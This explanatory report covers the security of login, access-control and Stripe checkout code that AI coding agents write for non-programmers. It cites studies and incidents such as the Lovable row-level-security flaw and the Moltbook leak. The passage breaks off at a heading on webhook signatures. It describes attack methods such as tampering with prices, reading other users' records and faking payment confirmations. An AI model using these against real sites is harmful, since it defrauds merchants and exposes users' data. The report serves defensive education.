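# AI agents building authentication and payment code for developers who cannot audit it

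## Who asks agents for login and checkout code, and what the code has to do

An AI coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes the code of a whole project from instructions in ordinary language. Since late 2024, companies such as Replit and Lovable have offered these agents to people who do not program. When these people ask for an online shop, booking site or membership site, they are also asking, often without thinking of it as a separate job, for code that logs users in, stores their personal data and takes their payments. A mistake in that code can expose every user's data or let users get the product without paying, and many of the people who ask for the code could not find the mistake if they looked.

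In this report, a builder is a person who asks an agent for an app and publishes it without being able to judge its code. This practice is popularly called vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for programming in which the person accepts the AI's code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term then widened to cover almost any software made by talking to an AI. Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) stays closer to Karpathy's meaning and defines it as describing goals in ordinary language and prompting again until the result is right, with minimal review of the code. The narrower sense is more useful here because the rest of this report depends on how much review the code gets.

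Many professional programmers use the same agents but read each change before they accept it, so they are not vibe coding in the narrow sense. A professional may also vibe-code a weekend prototype, but she can go back and review the code, which a builder cannot do. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding agents, and they stress that a level describes how someone uses an agent, so one product can be used at several levels. At the third level, the agent proposes edits and a person approves each set. At the fifth, the agent plans, writes and tests alone, and the person approves only the finished outcome, such as a published app. A builder is in effect always at the fifth level, whatever the settings, because clicking "accept" on code she cannot read is not a meaningful approval.

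### How builders work

A developer describes the app, lets the agent run it, looks at the screen, asks for changes and publishes. Jacob Eisner, a field engineer at Replit, demonstrated this to an audience in *Lowering the barrier to first charge*, a recorded talk on the payment company Stripe's site. He asked for an online shop selling pet rocks, with payments through Stripe. The agent began reading Stripe's documentation and started a second agent on the pages customers see while it worked on the code behind them. It then showed him a box for pasting a key from his Stripe account. He switched to a version he had made earlier in about an hour, whose shopping cart led straight to a Stripe payment page. A "Publish" button puts such an app on the public internet.

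Eisner also said that 90% of Replit's users never open the file tree, the list of files the agent has written. This is a round number from a vendor's talk, given without a method, but the layout of the tools makes it plausible. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) compared four popular products and found that Replit, Lovable and Bolt all put a chat window on the left and fill the rest of the screen with the running app. Cursor, which is sold to programmers, shows the code instead. All four let the user view the code on request. Replit also hosts the apps and runs their databases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). A builder can therefore publish a website without choosing, configuring or seeing the code, servers or database behind it.

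Some builders are careful. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a professor of primary education who was confident with software but not a programmer. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and worked through its bugs. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed without an expert's help. Other evidence suggests that checking is the weak point. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compared self-reports from non-developers, novice programmers and professionals. Non-developers relied most on letting the AI lead, and they reported more confusion or breakdown when checking quality. Professionals went back and forth with the model more and gave it more context. Fawzy and colleagues, who drew 518 accounts from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources, found many people skipping tests or handing the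 checking back to the AI that wrote the code. People who write about vibe coding online are not a random sample, so this shows that the habit exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### How many there are

Lovable publishes the most detailed figures. Its *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (12 August 2026) reports more than 60 million projects since Lovable's launch in November 2024 and over 900 million visits a month to the apps people have built. In June, The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* reported more than 50 million projects and about a million new ones each week, which is consistent with the August count.

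According to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of these people describe their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, in fields such as education, retail and healthcare. Over half of survey respondents said they were building a business, and another quarter had a side project they hoped would earn money. By August, more than a third of those hoping to earn money said they already had revenue. Lovable introduced its own payments feature only in February 2026.

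These numbers overstate the count of builders in the strict sense. A project may be an experiment that its owner dropped after ten minutes. A founder or designer in a "non-technical role" may read code well. The Next Web points out that a survey of a product's active users over-represents enthusiasts. Nobody outside the company has audited the data. Even if only one Lovable project in a hundred reached the public with a login page, that would still be 600,000 apps.

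Replit's totals are larger and harder to interpret. *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) gave 50 million users in March, including students, teachers and engineers. In June, the investor Brianne Kimmel put the number at over 60 million, most of them non-technical, when she interviewed Replit's president, Michele Catasta, for Worklife's *Building for 60M users and beyond*. In November, *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) reported that the company had moved "hundreds of millions of projects" to a new system. But Replit started in 2016 and spent its early years selling to schools, and its agent dates from September 2024, so many of those accounts and projects have nothing to do with agents. Catasta is clear that the product is now for people who have never written a line of code.

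Agents now read Stripe's documentation, which programmers use to connect apps to its payment service. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agent traffic to the documentation grew more than tenfold in 2025 and makes up nearly 40% of the total. Agents also send 70% of the requests for Stripe resources made through the company's command-line tool. Much of this activity must come from agents that professional programmers run, so the documentation share shows how often agents, rather than people, do the reading that comes before the payment code, but not how many of those agents work for builders.

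### One request through the four parts of an app

Suppose a yoga teacher who can't program wants to sell a $49-a-month membership to a library of recorded classes. Members sign up with an email address and a password, and they can leave a note about injuries so that she can suggest suitable classes. She gives an agent roughly this description, tries the result, asks for a calmer shade of green, and publishes it.

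Her app has four parts. The browser, on the member's phone or laptop, downloads the pages and runs the code that makes the buttons work. The server is a program on the platform's computers that receives and answers requests from browsers. The database keeps the lasting records of members, classes, injury notes and who has paid. Stripe, the payment provider, charges the card. When a member called Dana joins, the four parts work together as follows.

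1. Dana logs in. Her browser sends her email address and password to the server, which checks them against the database. This is authentication: establishing who a user is.
2. The server opens a session, the record that keeps her logged in between requests. It sends her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and attaches to every later request. Requests on the web arrive separately, and without the cookie the server could not connect Dana's next click with the password she typed a minute earlier.
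3. She presses "Join for $49 a month". The server finds her session and sends a request of its own to Stripe, to start a monthly subscription at that price. With it goes the teacher's secret key, a credential that lets a server act on an account with a provider. Anyone who holds the key can act on the account too, for instance by issuing refunds or listing its customers, so it must never reach a browser.
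4. Stripe returns the address of a payment page, and the server sends Dana's browser there. She types her card number on Stripe's page (a hosted checkout), so the number never passes through the yoga app.
5. Stripe charges the card and sends the teacher's server a webhook, a message that reports an event, in this case a completed payment. Dana might close her laptop before her browser gets back to the yoga app, so the server should rely on the webhook and not on her return. It marks her membership as active in the database.
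6. She opens a class. The server finds her session, looks up whether her membership is active and sends the video only if it is. This is authorization: deciding what a known user may see or do.

The teacher thinks of "members only" as one rule, but the code needs at least two checks, one for login and one for payment, because a person can log in without having paid. The injury notes need a different check, which lets Dana and every other paying member read only their own notes and lets the teacher read everyone's.

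### The browser belongs to the user

Of the four parts, the teacher's side controls only the server and the database. Stripe runs its own systems, and the user controls the browser. Every common desktop browser has developer tools that show the code a page has downloaded and the requests it sends. A user can change that code while it runs, or skip the page and write requests by hand with any address, price or member number. The server receives these requests in the same form as those sent by clicking a button.

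Users can bypass any rule that is enforced only in the browser. Hiding the "Watch" button from people who have not paid does not protect the video if the server will send it to anyone who requests the right address. If the browser sends the price with the order and the server passes it on to Stripe, a user can change $49 to $1. Anyone who visits the page can read a secret key left in its code. The server or the database must enforce every rule that matters on every request, because a user can send one request from the original page and the next from a modified one.

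Some apps have the browser query a hosted database directly, without going through a server program written by the builder. This design is legitimate and saves a good deal of code, but it leaves the access rules inside the database as the only protection against strangers accessing the records. If nobody has written those rules, the app has no other place to check requests.

### Why a missing check does not show

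Suppose two versions of the yoga app differ by one line. In both, the server receives a request for member profile 212, fetches the profile and sends it back. Only the first version checks that the profile belongs to the logged-in user and refuses the request if it doesn't. Dana is member 212, so she sees the same page in both versions when she opens her profile. The teacher's test account also works in both. The difference appears only when a logged-in user changes 212 to 213 in a request, which people don't normally do when looking over a new website.

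The agent's own testing can overlook a missing check for the same reason. Jha and colleagues describe a loop in which agents correct their own code. The system builds the project, runs its tests, and sends error messages and failed tests back to the model for another attempt. An app with a missing check does everything it should, but it also allows something it should not, without causing an error or crash. The loop will not catch this unless someone writes a test that attempts the forbidden action and expects a refusal.

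| Request to the yoga app | Right response | Does the teacher try it? |
|---|---|---|
| A paying member opens a class | The video plays | Yes |
| A logged-out visitor opens the members' page | The login page | Probably |
| A logged-in person who never paid requests the video's address directly | Refusal | No |
| A member requests another member's injury notes | Refusal | No |
| A stranger sends the server a forged "payment completed" message | Refusal | No, and no button in the app would let her |

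The teacher tests the short list of things the app should do, which more or less comes from her own description of it. An attacker tries everything else, which the app should refuse, and needs to find only one gap. Code that works but isn't secure gives the same results on her list as secure code, so she can't tell them apart this way, however carefully she tests.

Complaints push the teacher toward looser access checks. A paying member who cannot open her class will email the teacher by the evening, but people who notice that a loose check gives them free classes or other people's notes have no reason to write. The teacher then takes the one complaint she received to the agent, that members cannot see their videos, and the quickest fix is to loosen the check.

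## Login, sessions and access rules: how agent-written code works and where it fails

The yoga teacher's description says only one thing about login, which is that members sign up with an email address and a password. To build this, the agent has to write code for sign-up, password storage, sessions, logout and forgotten passwords, and each needs checks that she will never see working. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports which of these checks five AI coding tools wrote unprompted when each built the same small login system.

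### Sign-up and password storage

When Dana signs up, her browser sends the server an email address and a password. Correct code reads only those two fields and sets everything else itself. Code that saves whatever fields arrive works just as well in a test, but it lets a stranger add a field such as "role: teacher" to the request and become an owner of the site. The server should also email Dana a link and wait for her to click it, because otherwise anyone can open an account with her address.

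Singh and colleagues pasted a summary of password guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, into some of their prompts. The guidance sets a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only safeguard. Sites should reject passwords on lists of common or leaked ones, and they should not require special mixtures of characters or regular changes.

The server must not store the password itself, because databases leak. Antipov reports in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026) that UpGuard, a security company, found an open database with almost 5,000 client records and 884 plain-text passwords from a service for people moving to Canada. Many people reuse passwords, so a leak like this can also give attackers access to their email accounts.

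The server should store a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that turns any text into a fixed-length string and that nobody knows how to reverse. At login, the server hashes what Dana typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the table has to hash one guess after another and compare each result with the stored hash.

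The speed of the function determines how long that takes. General-purpose functions such as SHA-256 are designed to be fast, and one good graphics card can compute roughly ten billion hashes a second. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords made of eight lower-case letters, so the card can try them all in about 21 seconds. Password functions such as bcrypt, PBKDF2 and Argon2 deliberately repeat their work until each guess takes, say, a tenth of a second. Dana doesn't notice the delay at login, but trying every password would take one processor about 660 years, or a thousand processors about eight months.

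The server also needs a salt, a random value that it creates for each member, adds to the password before hashing and stores beside the hash. Two members who both chose "sunflower" then have different hashes, so the thief has to repeat the whole search for each member instead of running it once against the entire table.

Agents mostly get password hashing right. Four of the five tools used a slow hashing function even when the prompt didn't mention security. The fifth, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, used a fast SHA function. Most tools probably did well because common web libraries offer slow salted hashing as a single command.

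### Login and limits on guessing

A login page should respond the same way to a wrong password as to an unknown email address, or strangers can find out who has an account by trying addresses. Four of the five tools built it this way unprompted.

The server should also count failed logins. Without a limit, a program can keep guessing passwords for Dana's account, and the slow hash only slows it down. The NIST guidance allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row. The server has to count failures by network address as well as by account, because attackers often take a list of emails and passwords leaked from another site and try each pair once. A permanent lock would let anyone shut Dana out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Growing delays between attempts avoid this.

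Under the novice prompt, none of the five tools wrote code that locked accounts after repeated failed logins. The teacher would have no reason to notice, since she knows her own password and an occasional typo wouldn't trigger a lockout anyway.

### Session cookies, expiry and logout

After login, the cookie stands in for the password. Anyone who holds a copy of Dana's cookie looks like Dana to the server. The session ID inside it therefore has to be random and long (NIST's minimum is 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities), and the server should issue a new one at each login, so that an ID someone planted in her browser beforehand is worthless. The server also attaches flags to the cookie, which are instructions to the browser:

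- **HttpOnly** hides the cookie from scripts on the page. Suppose someone types a script into the injury-notes box, and the app displays notes without disarming any code in them. The script runs when the teacher opens the note, and without this flag it can copy her cookie.
- **Secure** restricts the cookie to encrypted connections. Without it, a person on the same café Wi-Fi may be able to read the cookie from an unencrypted request.
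- **SameSite** restricts the cookie on requests that start from other websites. At the common "Lax" setting, the browser still sends it when Dana follows a link to the yoga site, but not when another site submits a form there.

The SameSite cookie attribute helps against cross-site request forgery (CSRF). Suppose Dana is logged in to the yoga app and opens an unrelated page. Without her noticing, that page makes her browser submit the yoga app's "change email address" form with a stranger's address in it. If the browser attaches her cookie, the server accepts the request as hers. The standard defence is a random token that the server puts in its own forms and checks when they are submitted, because the other site can't read it. Chrome defaults to SameSite=Lax when a site doesn't set the attribute, but not every browser does.

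Sessions should also expire. An inactivity timeout logs Dana out after a period without requests, and an absolute timeout logs her out after a fixed time even if she is active. These protect her if she forgets to log out on a library computer, and they limit how long a stolen cookie works. NIST's limits depend on the risk. It recommends a new login every 30 days for ordinary sites, and at the next level up it requires one every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity.

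A complete logout deletes the cookie from the browser and cancels the session on the server. Deleting the cookie is enough for Dana to see the login page again. Singh and colleagues made every tool use Flask, a Python framework that by default stores the whole session in a signed cookie and keeps nothing on the server. An app that uses this default can delete Dana's cookie at logout, but a stolen copy will keep working until it expires.

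### Forgotten passwords

Dana types her email address into a password reset form. The server creates a long random token, stores a hash of it with an expiry time of perhaps half an hour, and emails her a link containing the token. When she opens the link and picks a new password, the server looks up the token's account and changes only that account's password. Then it deletes the token and ends every open session on the account, in case an intruder has been using it.

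The feature still works for Dana if most of these precautions are missing. If the token is a six-digit number and nothing limits attempts, a stranger can request a reset for her and guess the token. If the token never expires, an old email can still open the account years later. In the worst version, the browser sends both a token and an account number, and the server checks only that the token exists. Anyone can then request a reset for their own account and use that token to set the teacher's password. Slow hashing doesn't help, because the attacker logs in with a correct password.

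### Sign in with Google

The "sign in with Google" button uses OAuth, a standard that lets one site rely on another for login or for access to data. The app never handles the password, but it has to do other checks instead.

1. Dana presses the button. The server creates two random values, the "state" and the "verifier", and saves both with her session. It sends her browser to Google with the state and a hash of the verifier.
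2. Dana logs in at Google and agrees to share her name and email address.
3. Google sends her browser back to the yoga app with a one-time code and the same state.
4. The server compares the state with the one it saved, and refuses if they differ.
5. The server sends Google the code and the verifier. Google hashes the verifier, checks it against the hash from step 1, and returns a signed statement of who Dana is.
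6. The server checks that Google issued this statement for the yoga app and not for some other site. Then it opens a session, just as it would after a password login.

The state value ties the redirect back from Google to the browser that started the login. Without that check, an attacker can begin a login with his own Google account, stop before the last step, and trick Dana's browser into finishing it. Dana is then logged in to his account, and he can read any injury note she writes there. If the app lets existing members link a Google account, the same trick can attach his Google account to her membership, and he can then log in as Dana.

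This use of a hashed verifier is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It protects the one-time code, which passes through the browser's address bar and can end up in logs or be read by another program on the device. A thief who has the code but not the verifier can't use it. If the server ties the verifier to Dana's session, PKCE also blocks the forged return, because the attacker's code doesn't match her verifier.

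The button works the same for honest users with or without steps 4 and 6. Singh and colleagues did not test OAuth or password resets, and they list OAuth as future work.

### What five tools wrote under four prompts

Singh and colleagues compared Google Antigravity running Gemini 3.1 Pro, the free tier of the Cursor editor, OpenAI Codex running GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Each built a Flask website with a landing page, a registration page, a login page and a dashboard for logged-in users. The researchers required handwritten database queries instead of a library that writes them, to see whether the tools would prevent SQL injection on their own. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a box such as the email field. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately.

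The novice prompt described the pages and asked for simple code without mentioning security. The second was identical except that it asked for a "secure and clean" system instead of a "clean" one. The third added several dozen points from the NIST guidance. In the last stage, the researchers gave the tool the NIST points again and told it to review its earlier code, list which points were complete, partial or missing, and fix the gaps.

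They checked the code by hand against a list of controls drawn from NIST, Flask's recommended practice and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance. Then they ran the apps on their own machine and attacked them. They sent long lists of passwords to the login page, replayed copied cookies in a second browser, submitted forged forms and inspected the cookies and headers that came back. They also ran an AI attack tool, HackingBuddyGPT, against the apps and confirmed its findings by hand. The numbers below show how many of the five tools wrote code that had the control in full.

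| Control | Novice prompt | "Secure" added | NIST points added | Self-audit against NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised queries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Logout clears the session | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow password hashing | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| HttpOnly flag | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SameSite flag | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Secure flag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Absolute timeout | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Inactivity timeout | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
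| Account lockout | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

One of the five tools produced code with CSRF protection under the first two prompts, and three did once the prompt included the NIST points. After the self-audit, at least one app still lacked it.

The novice prompt ended with a request for "production-ready" code. A business owner would reasonably take that to include whatever a public website needs, so the request arguably already covered security, in the only words a builder is likely to know. Adding the word "secure" helped a little. The lockout and the inactivity timeout that appeared after that change both came from Copilot with Sonnet 4.6, which performed best overall.

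Singh and colleagues attribute the pattern to scope, since a parameterised query is a local matter, whereas timeouts and CSRF protection require thinking about the whole application. This explanation fits the lockout, which requires storing earlier failed logins, but it fits the cookie flags poorly, since each takes one line of configuration. Visibility may matter as much. Someone will notice a broken logout button, and a query without parameters can crash when a member called O'Brien signs up, but nobody using the site will see that a SameSite flag is missing. Setting the Secure flag can even cause trouble in testing, because a browser may refuse to send the cookie over an unencrypted connection.

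The table's results are tentative for several reasons. It covers twenty apps, one for each combination of tool and prompt, with no repeat runs, so a difference of one tool may be chance. The researchers graded the apps partly against the same NIST guidance they had pasted into the prompt, which favours the last two columns. Some marks seem to record whether the code sets a control explicitly rather than whether the app has it. For example, Flask turns HttpOnly on by default, so apps marked as lacking it may have had it. The cookie replay test is also harsh, since a copied session cookie works on many well-built sites. The models are old enough that current agents may do better.

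None of this improves the novice column, where no app had a lockout or an inactivity timeout, but it weakens the paper's conclusion that repeated prompting is "strictly required". Between the third prompt and the self-audit, the table shows one more lockout, one more inactivity timeout and two more Secure flags.

### The missing ownership check

The dashboard in this experiment showed each user a welcome message and nothing else, so the tools never had to decide whose records a user may read. The yoga app has to decide that all the time. The server code for showing a member's profile should look roughly like this:

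```
on request "show profile N":
    user = find_session(cookie)
    if there is no user: refuse
    profile = fetch profile N from the database
    if profile.owner is not user
       and user is not the teacher: refuse      <- easily forgotten
    send profile
```

Without the ownership check, the code still blocks logged-out visitors, but any member can try each profile number and read every injury note in the app. This is broken access control, a flaw that lets users reach data or actions they aren't authorized to use. Long random identifiers are harder to guess than profile numbers, but the check is still necessary because identifiers appear in links, shared pages and other server responses.

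Every action that takes a record's number needs its own permission check, including editing, deleting and exporting. If the check is missing on editing, a member can change the teacher's email address to his own and then request a password reset. It is safer to take the user's identity from the session and never from the request, so that "show my profile" has no number to tamper with.

Professional teams forget this check too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* reports a flaw that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in the dashboard of Supabase, a company that hosts databases. An AI feature took the names of an organisation and a project from the request. It looked up the organisation's rules on sharing data with AI, then let the AI read the project without checking that the project belonged to that organisation. A user in two organisations could therefore have the AI read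 the stricter one's data under the looser one's rules. Anthropic's model rated the flaw as medium severity.

### Row-level security

In apps that let the browser query the database directly, this check has to go into the database. Many agent-built apps work this way, often with a Supabase database and a public key in the page's code. The key identifies the project and gives little protection. Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a partner's scanning service, says that limited access through this key is expected and that safety depends on correct row-level security.

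Row-level security is a set of rules that the database applies to each record before reading or changing it. For the injury notes, the rules would be:

```
table injury_notes: row-level security ON
    read:    only if note.owner = logged-in user, or user is the teacher
    change:  only if note.owner = logged-in user
```

When Dana's browser requests all notes, the database returns only hers. If someone leaves row-level security off and the public key has permission to read the table, the same request returns everyone's notes.

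Once row-level security is on, a table with no rules returns nothing, so the app shows an empty page, the builder complains, and the agent has to write a rule. The quickest way to fill the page again is a rule with the condition "true", which every request meets. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, warns against using this rule on sensitive tables, but a tool that checks only whether a rule exists will not flag it.

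Rules for reading and for writing are also separate, so a table can be private and still let strangers alter it. Palmer points out that the rules apply to whole rows. If Dana's row holds both her display name and her membership status, a rule that lets her edit her own row lets her mark herself as a paying member. The builder has to put the status in a separate table that members can't change, restrict which columns members can edit, or move the update to a server.

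### The Lovable flaw

Palmer's warnings came from investigating apps built with Lovable. His *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes how, on 20 March 2025, he examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. When he altered one of the requests his browser sent to the database, the database returned the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same thing. They found 303 database addresses with inadequate rules, in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services such as Google Maps.

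The script never logged in or went beyond the home page, so it probably missed a lot. It may also have counted some tables that their owners meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't say how many. He worked at Replit, which competes directly with Lovable, and that is a reason for caution about his tone. But he reports that an engineer at Palantir, an unrelated software company, independently found the same flaw and posted about it in April.

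On 24 April Lovable released a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was correct. A month later he went back to Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained and which by then charged for its service. The database now restricted requests from logged-in users but not requests without a login. He could read the records again, and he added one of his own with its payment status set to "paid", without going through Stripe.

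Palmer published the flaw on 29 May 2025 as CVE-2025-48757. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the flaw because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database, each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. INCIBE's entry still listed the dispute in April 2026.

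That division of responsibility works for a customer who can read a database rule. Most of Lovable's users have non-technical roles, and its agent chose the design in which everything depends on such rules.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. He also spoke of his vision for its technical architecture, so he was probably better equipped than the yoga teacher. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors on 31 January 2026 and found the Supabase key in the page's code within minutes. The key is normally visible there, but the database had no row-level security to limit what it could access.

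Anyone could read roughly 4.75 million records. These included login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some containing users' OpenAI keys in plain text. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent.

The repair took four rounds. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and by 23:29 the Moltbook team had closed the tables of agents and owners. A second fix protected the messages. At 00:31 the researchers found that anyone could still rewrite any post, and they proved it by editing one. The team blocked that at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a future product, and the team closed those at 01:00. Wiz's researchers checked after every fix, but a builder working alone with an agent would probably have stopped after the first one, when the reported tables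 were safe and the site worked.

The same database showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. Moltbook had no rate limit on registration, so one person could create millions of agents.

### Open databases in 2026

Open databases were still easy to find in the autumn of 2026. UpGuard collected about 300,000 web domains that appeared to use Supabase and, as Antipov recounts, found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read. UpGuard looked first for a table called "users", so it could miss databases that use other names. The sample covers Supabase sites in general, including ones that professionals wrote. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a vendor's page, reports that UpGuard counted 9,104 databases with personal data. UpGuard mostly inferred this from the names of tables and fields, but it examined a few databases more closely. One belonged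 to a platform for makers of adult content and held records on 65,467 users, with dates of birth and details from identity documents. Another held more than 100,000 text messages from a service for one-time login codes, which could help an attacker get past the second login step on other sites.

Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, and the newspaper Handelsblatt looked only at Lovable projects. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) summarises the results. Of 159,041 projects in a public web archive, 34,545 used Supabase, and the firm counted 24,664 pages that sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Many of these pages must be harmless, since a shop has to show its products to strangers. The 7,403 pages whose records included email addresses are more worrying, although some of those will be addresses that businesses wanted to publish. One forum exposed over 80,000 profiles.

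Some apps have no access control at all. In May, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of them containing sensitive company data. On some of these tools, a new app was public unless its maker changed a setting. Lovable's own platform also had an authorization flaw. It allowed unauthorized access to chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026). Lovable denied that this was a data breach.

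Supabase has since changed its defaults. Tables created in its dashboard get row-level security automatically, but agents usually create tables by other routes, which can bypass that setting. Antipov reports a broader change, under which new tables in projects created from 30 May 2026 cannot be reached from the browser until someone grants permission. Supabase scheduled the same change for existing projects on 30 October, and Abbi Labs confirms that it took effect. If someone forgets to grant permission, the app now fails visibly instead of silently exposing data. Tables created before the change keep their old permissions until their owners change them, and an agent can still clear a permission error by opening a new table to everyone.

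## Taking payments: how agent-written checkout code works and where it fails

Access rules protect records in one database, but a payment adds a second set of records, kept by another company. Stripe has a list of charges, and the yoga app has a list of who may watch the classes. Each member's entry in the app is her entitlement, the record of what she has paid for and may use. Most payment flaws make the two lists disagree, so the app treats someone as a paying member when Stripe has no matching charge. Hosted checkout keeps Dana's card number out of the app, but the agent still has to write the code that keeps the two lists consistent.

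Human programmers made mistakes in checkout code long before agents did. In *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), Wang, Chen and colleagues examined stores that took payment through PayPal, Amazon Payments and Google Checkout. They found ways to underpay or avoid paying in two popular shop programs, NopCommerce and Interspire, and at the retailers Buy.com and JR.com. They also found a flaw in code that Amazon supplied to stores. The attacks worked by sending web requests in an order or with contents that the stores' programmers had not expected, and they required a computer and about $25. The vendors fixed all the flaws after the researchers reported them.

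Wang and colleagues' rule is that a store should mark an item as paid only when a payment goes from this shopper to this store, covers only this purchase, and equals its price. Each part of the rule needs its own check, but a store that leaves one out still handles every honest purchase correctly.

### Setting the price

When Dana presses "Join for $49 a month", her browser needs to send the server only her choice of the monthly plan. The server takes the price from its own settings and sends it to Stripe. If the code instead reads the amount from the browser's request, Dana still pays $49 because the page sends 49, and the teacher's test purchase goes through. But someone who edits the request can choose his own price, and a subscription will charge him that price every month.

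NopCommerce's PayPal checkout set the right price but sent it to PayPal through the shopper's browser. The store never compared the amount PayPal received with the amount due. On their own test store, Wang and colleagues changed the price in transit and bought a $17.76 item for $1.76, and the store's invoice still showed a payment of $17.76. The safest code therefore sets the price on the server and also checks the amount Stripe reports after payment.

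Other values can also change the price. If the browser sends a Stripe price ID, the server has to check that the price is one the teacher currently offers, or a user could pick the $1 price that the teacher created for testing. The server also has to check quantities. If the teacher sells mats at $30 and the server adds up the cart itself, an order for one membership and minus one mat comes to $19. SecurityWeek reports a test by the security company Tenzai in which four of five coding agents allowed negative orders when the prompt didn't say that orders must be positive. Three of the five allowed products with a negative price.

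### Whose payment it is

The server attaches Dana's member number to the checkout so that it can later match the payment to her account. It should take the number from her session, as it does for the injury notes. Accepting it from the browser does little harm at this point, since the most a stranger can do is pay for somebody else.

The same shortcut is worse on the billing page, where members change their card, read their invoices or cancel. Stripe can host this page, and the server asks Stripe to open it for a particular customer. If the server takes the customer ID from the browser, any member can send another member's ID, open that person's billing page and cancel their subscription.

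Some apps match payments to accounts by email address instead. If Dana logs in with her personal address but types her work address at checkout, Stripe charges her $49 and the app finds no account to credit.

### The secret key

Stripe gives each account a secret key and a publishable key, which is allowed to appear in the browser. The builder handles the secret key only once, when pasting it into the agent's box. Eisner calls this a two-minute process in his Replit demonstration on Stripe's site. The secret key's safety then depends on where the agent puts the code that uses it. If that code runs in the page, every visitor downloads the key.

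In *Building security-first Stripe integrations*, Kelly and Punjabi of Stripe's security staff describe a developer who built a startup with an AI coding agent. The agent put the live secret key in the page's code, where anyone could read it by choosing "view source" in the browser. Attackers found the key and began sending requests to Stripe on the developer's account. The speakers took the story from a social media post and gave no name or sum, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often. They add that human engineers also leak keys, for example through logs and chat messages.

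A thief with an unrestricted Stripe key can issue refunds and change where Stripe sends the account's payouts. A leaked key unrelated to payments can also be expensive. The post *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, on Google's developer forum, describes an agent that put a key for the Gemini model in a page's public code without a warning. Someone found the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges.

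The teacher could check for this flaw without reading any code. Stripe's live secret keys begin with "sk_live", and the browser's developer tools can search everything a page has downloaded for those characters. Attackers can run the same search automatically on thousands of sites. If she finds the key, she has to replace it at Stripe, because deleting it from the page doesn't disable copies that others have made.

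A restricted key limits the damage if it is stolen. Kelly created one that could only take payments, and Stripe refused when her demonstration shop tried to issue a refund with it. Punjabi points out that a thief trying out such a key causes a burst of refusals in the account's log, which can serve as a warning. An unrestricted key causes no such burst because every request succeeds.

### Proving that Dana paid

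After Dana pays, Stripe's page sends her browser to a "thank you" page on the yoga site. The simplest code activates the membership when this page loads. Anyone who knows its address can then type it in and become a member without paying.

The server can instead ask Stripe whether someone has paid for this checkout. It must also check that the checkout belongs to Dana and that she hasn't already used it for something else. Buy.com appears to have missed this kind of reuse. Wang and colleagues paid for one order, then sent its payment token again with a different order. They got an alcohol tester and a phone charger free this way, and later returned both.

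*Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) includes the written contract for a payments module that agents built. Under the contract, the server must take the user's identity from the login token. It must also fetch the payment from Stripe and confirm that it succeeded before marking an invoice as paid. If the payment failed, the server must set the invoice back to unpaid. The teacher's description leaves details like these to the agent.

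Checking the payment when the browser returns to the app doesn't help if the buyer closes her laptop first. On Stripe's developer blog, an adviser who reviews large customers' payment code describes an integration in which the browser had to send another request to create the order after the bank had set the buyer's money aside. If the buyer closed the tab before the browser sent that request, the bank held the money but no order existed, and the software reported no error. Webhooks avoid this because Stripe's server sends them to the app's server.

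### Webhook signatures

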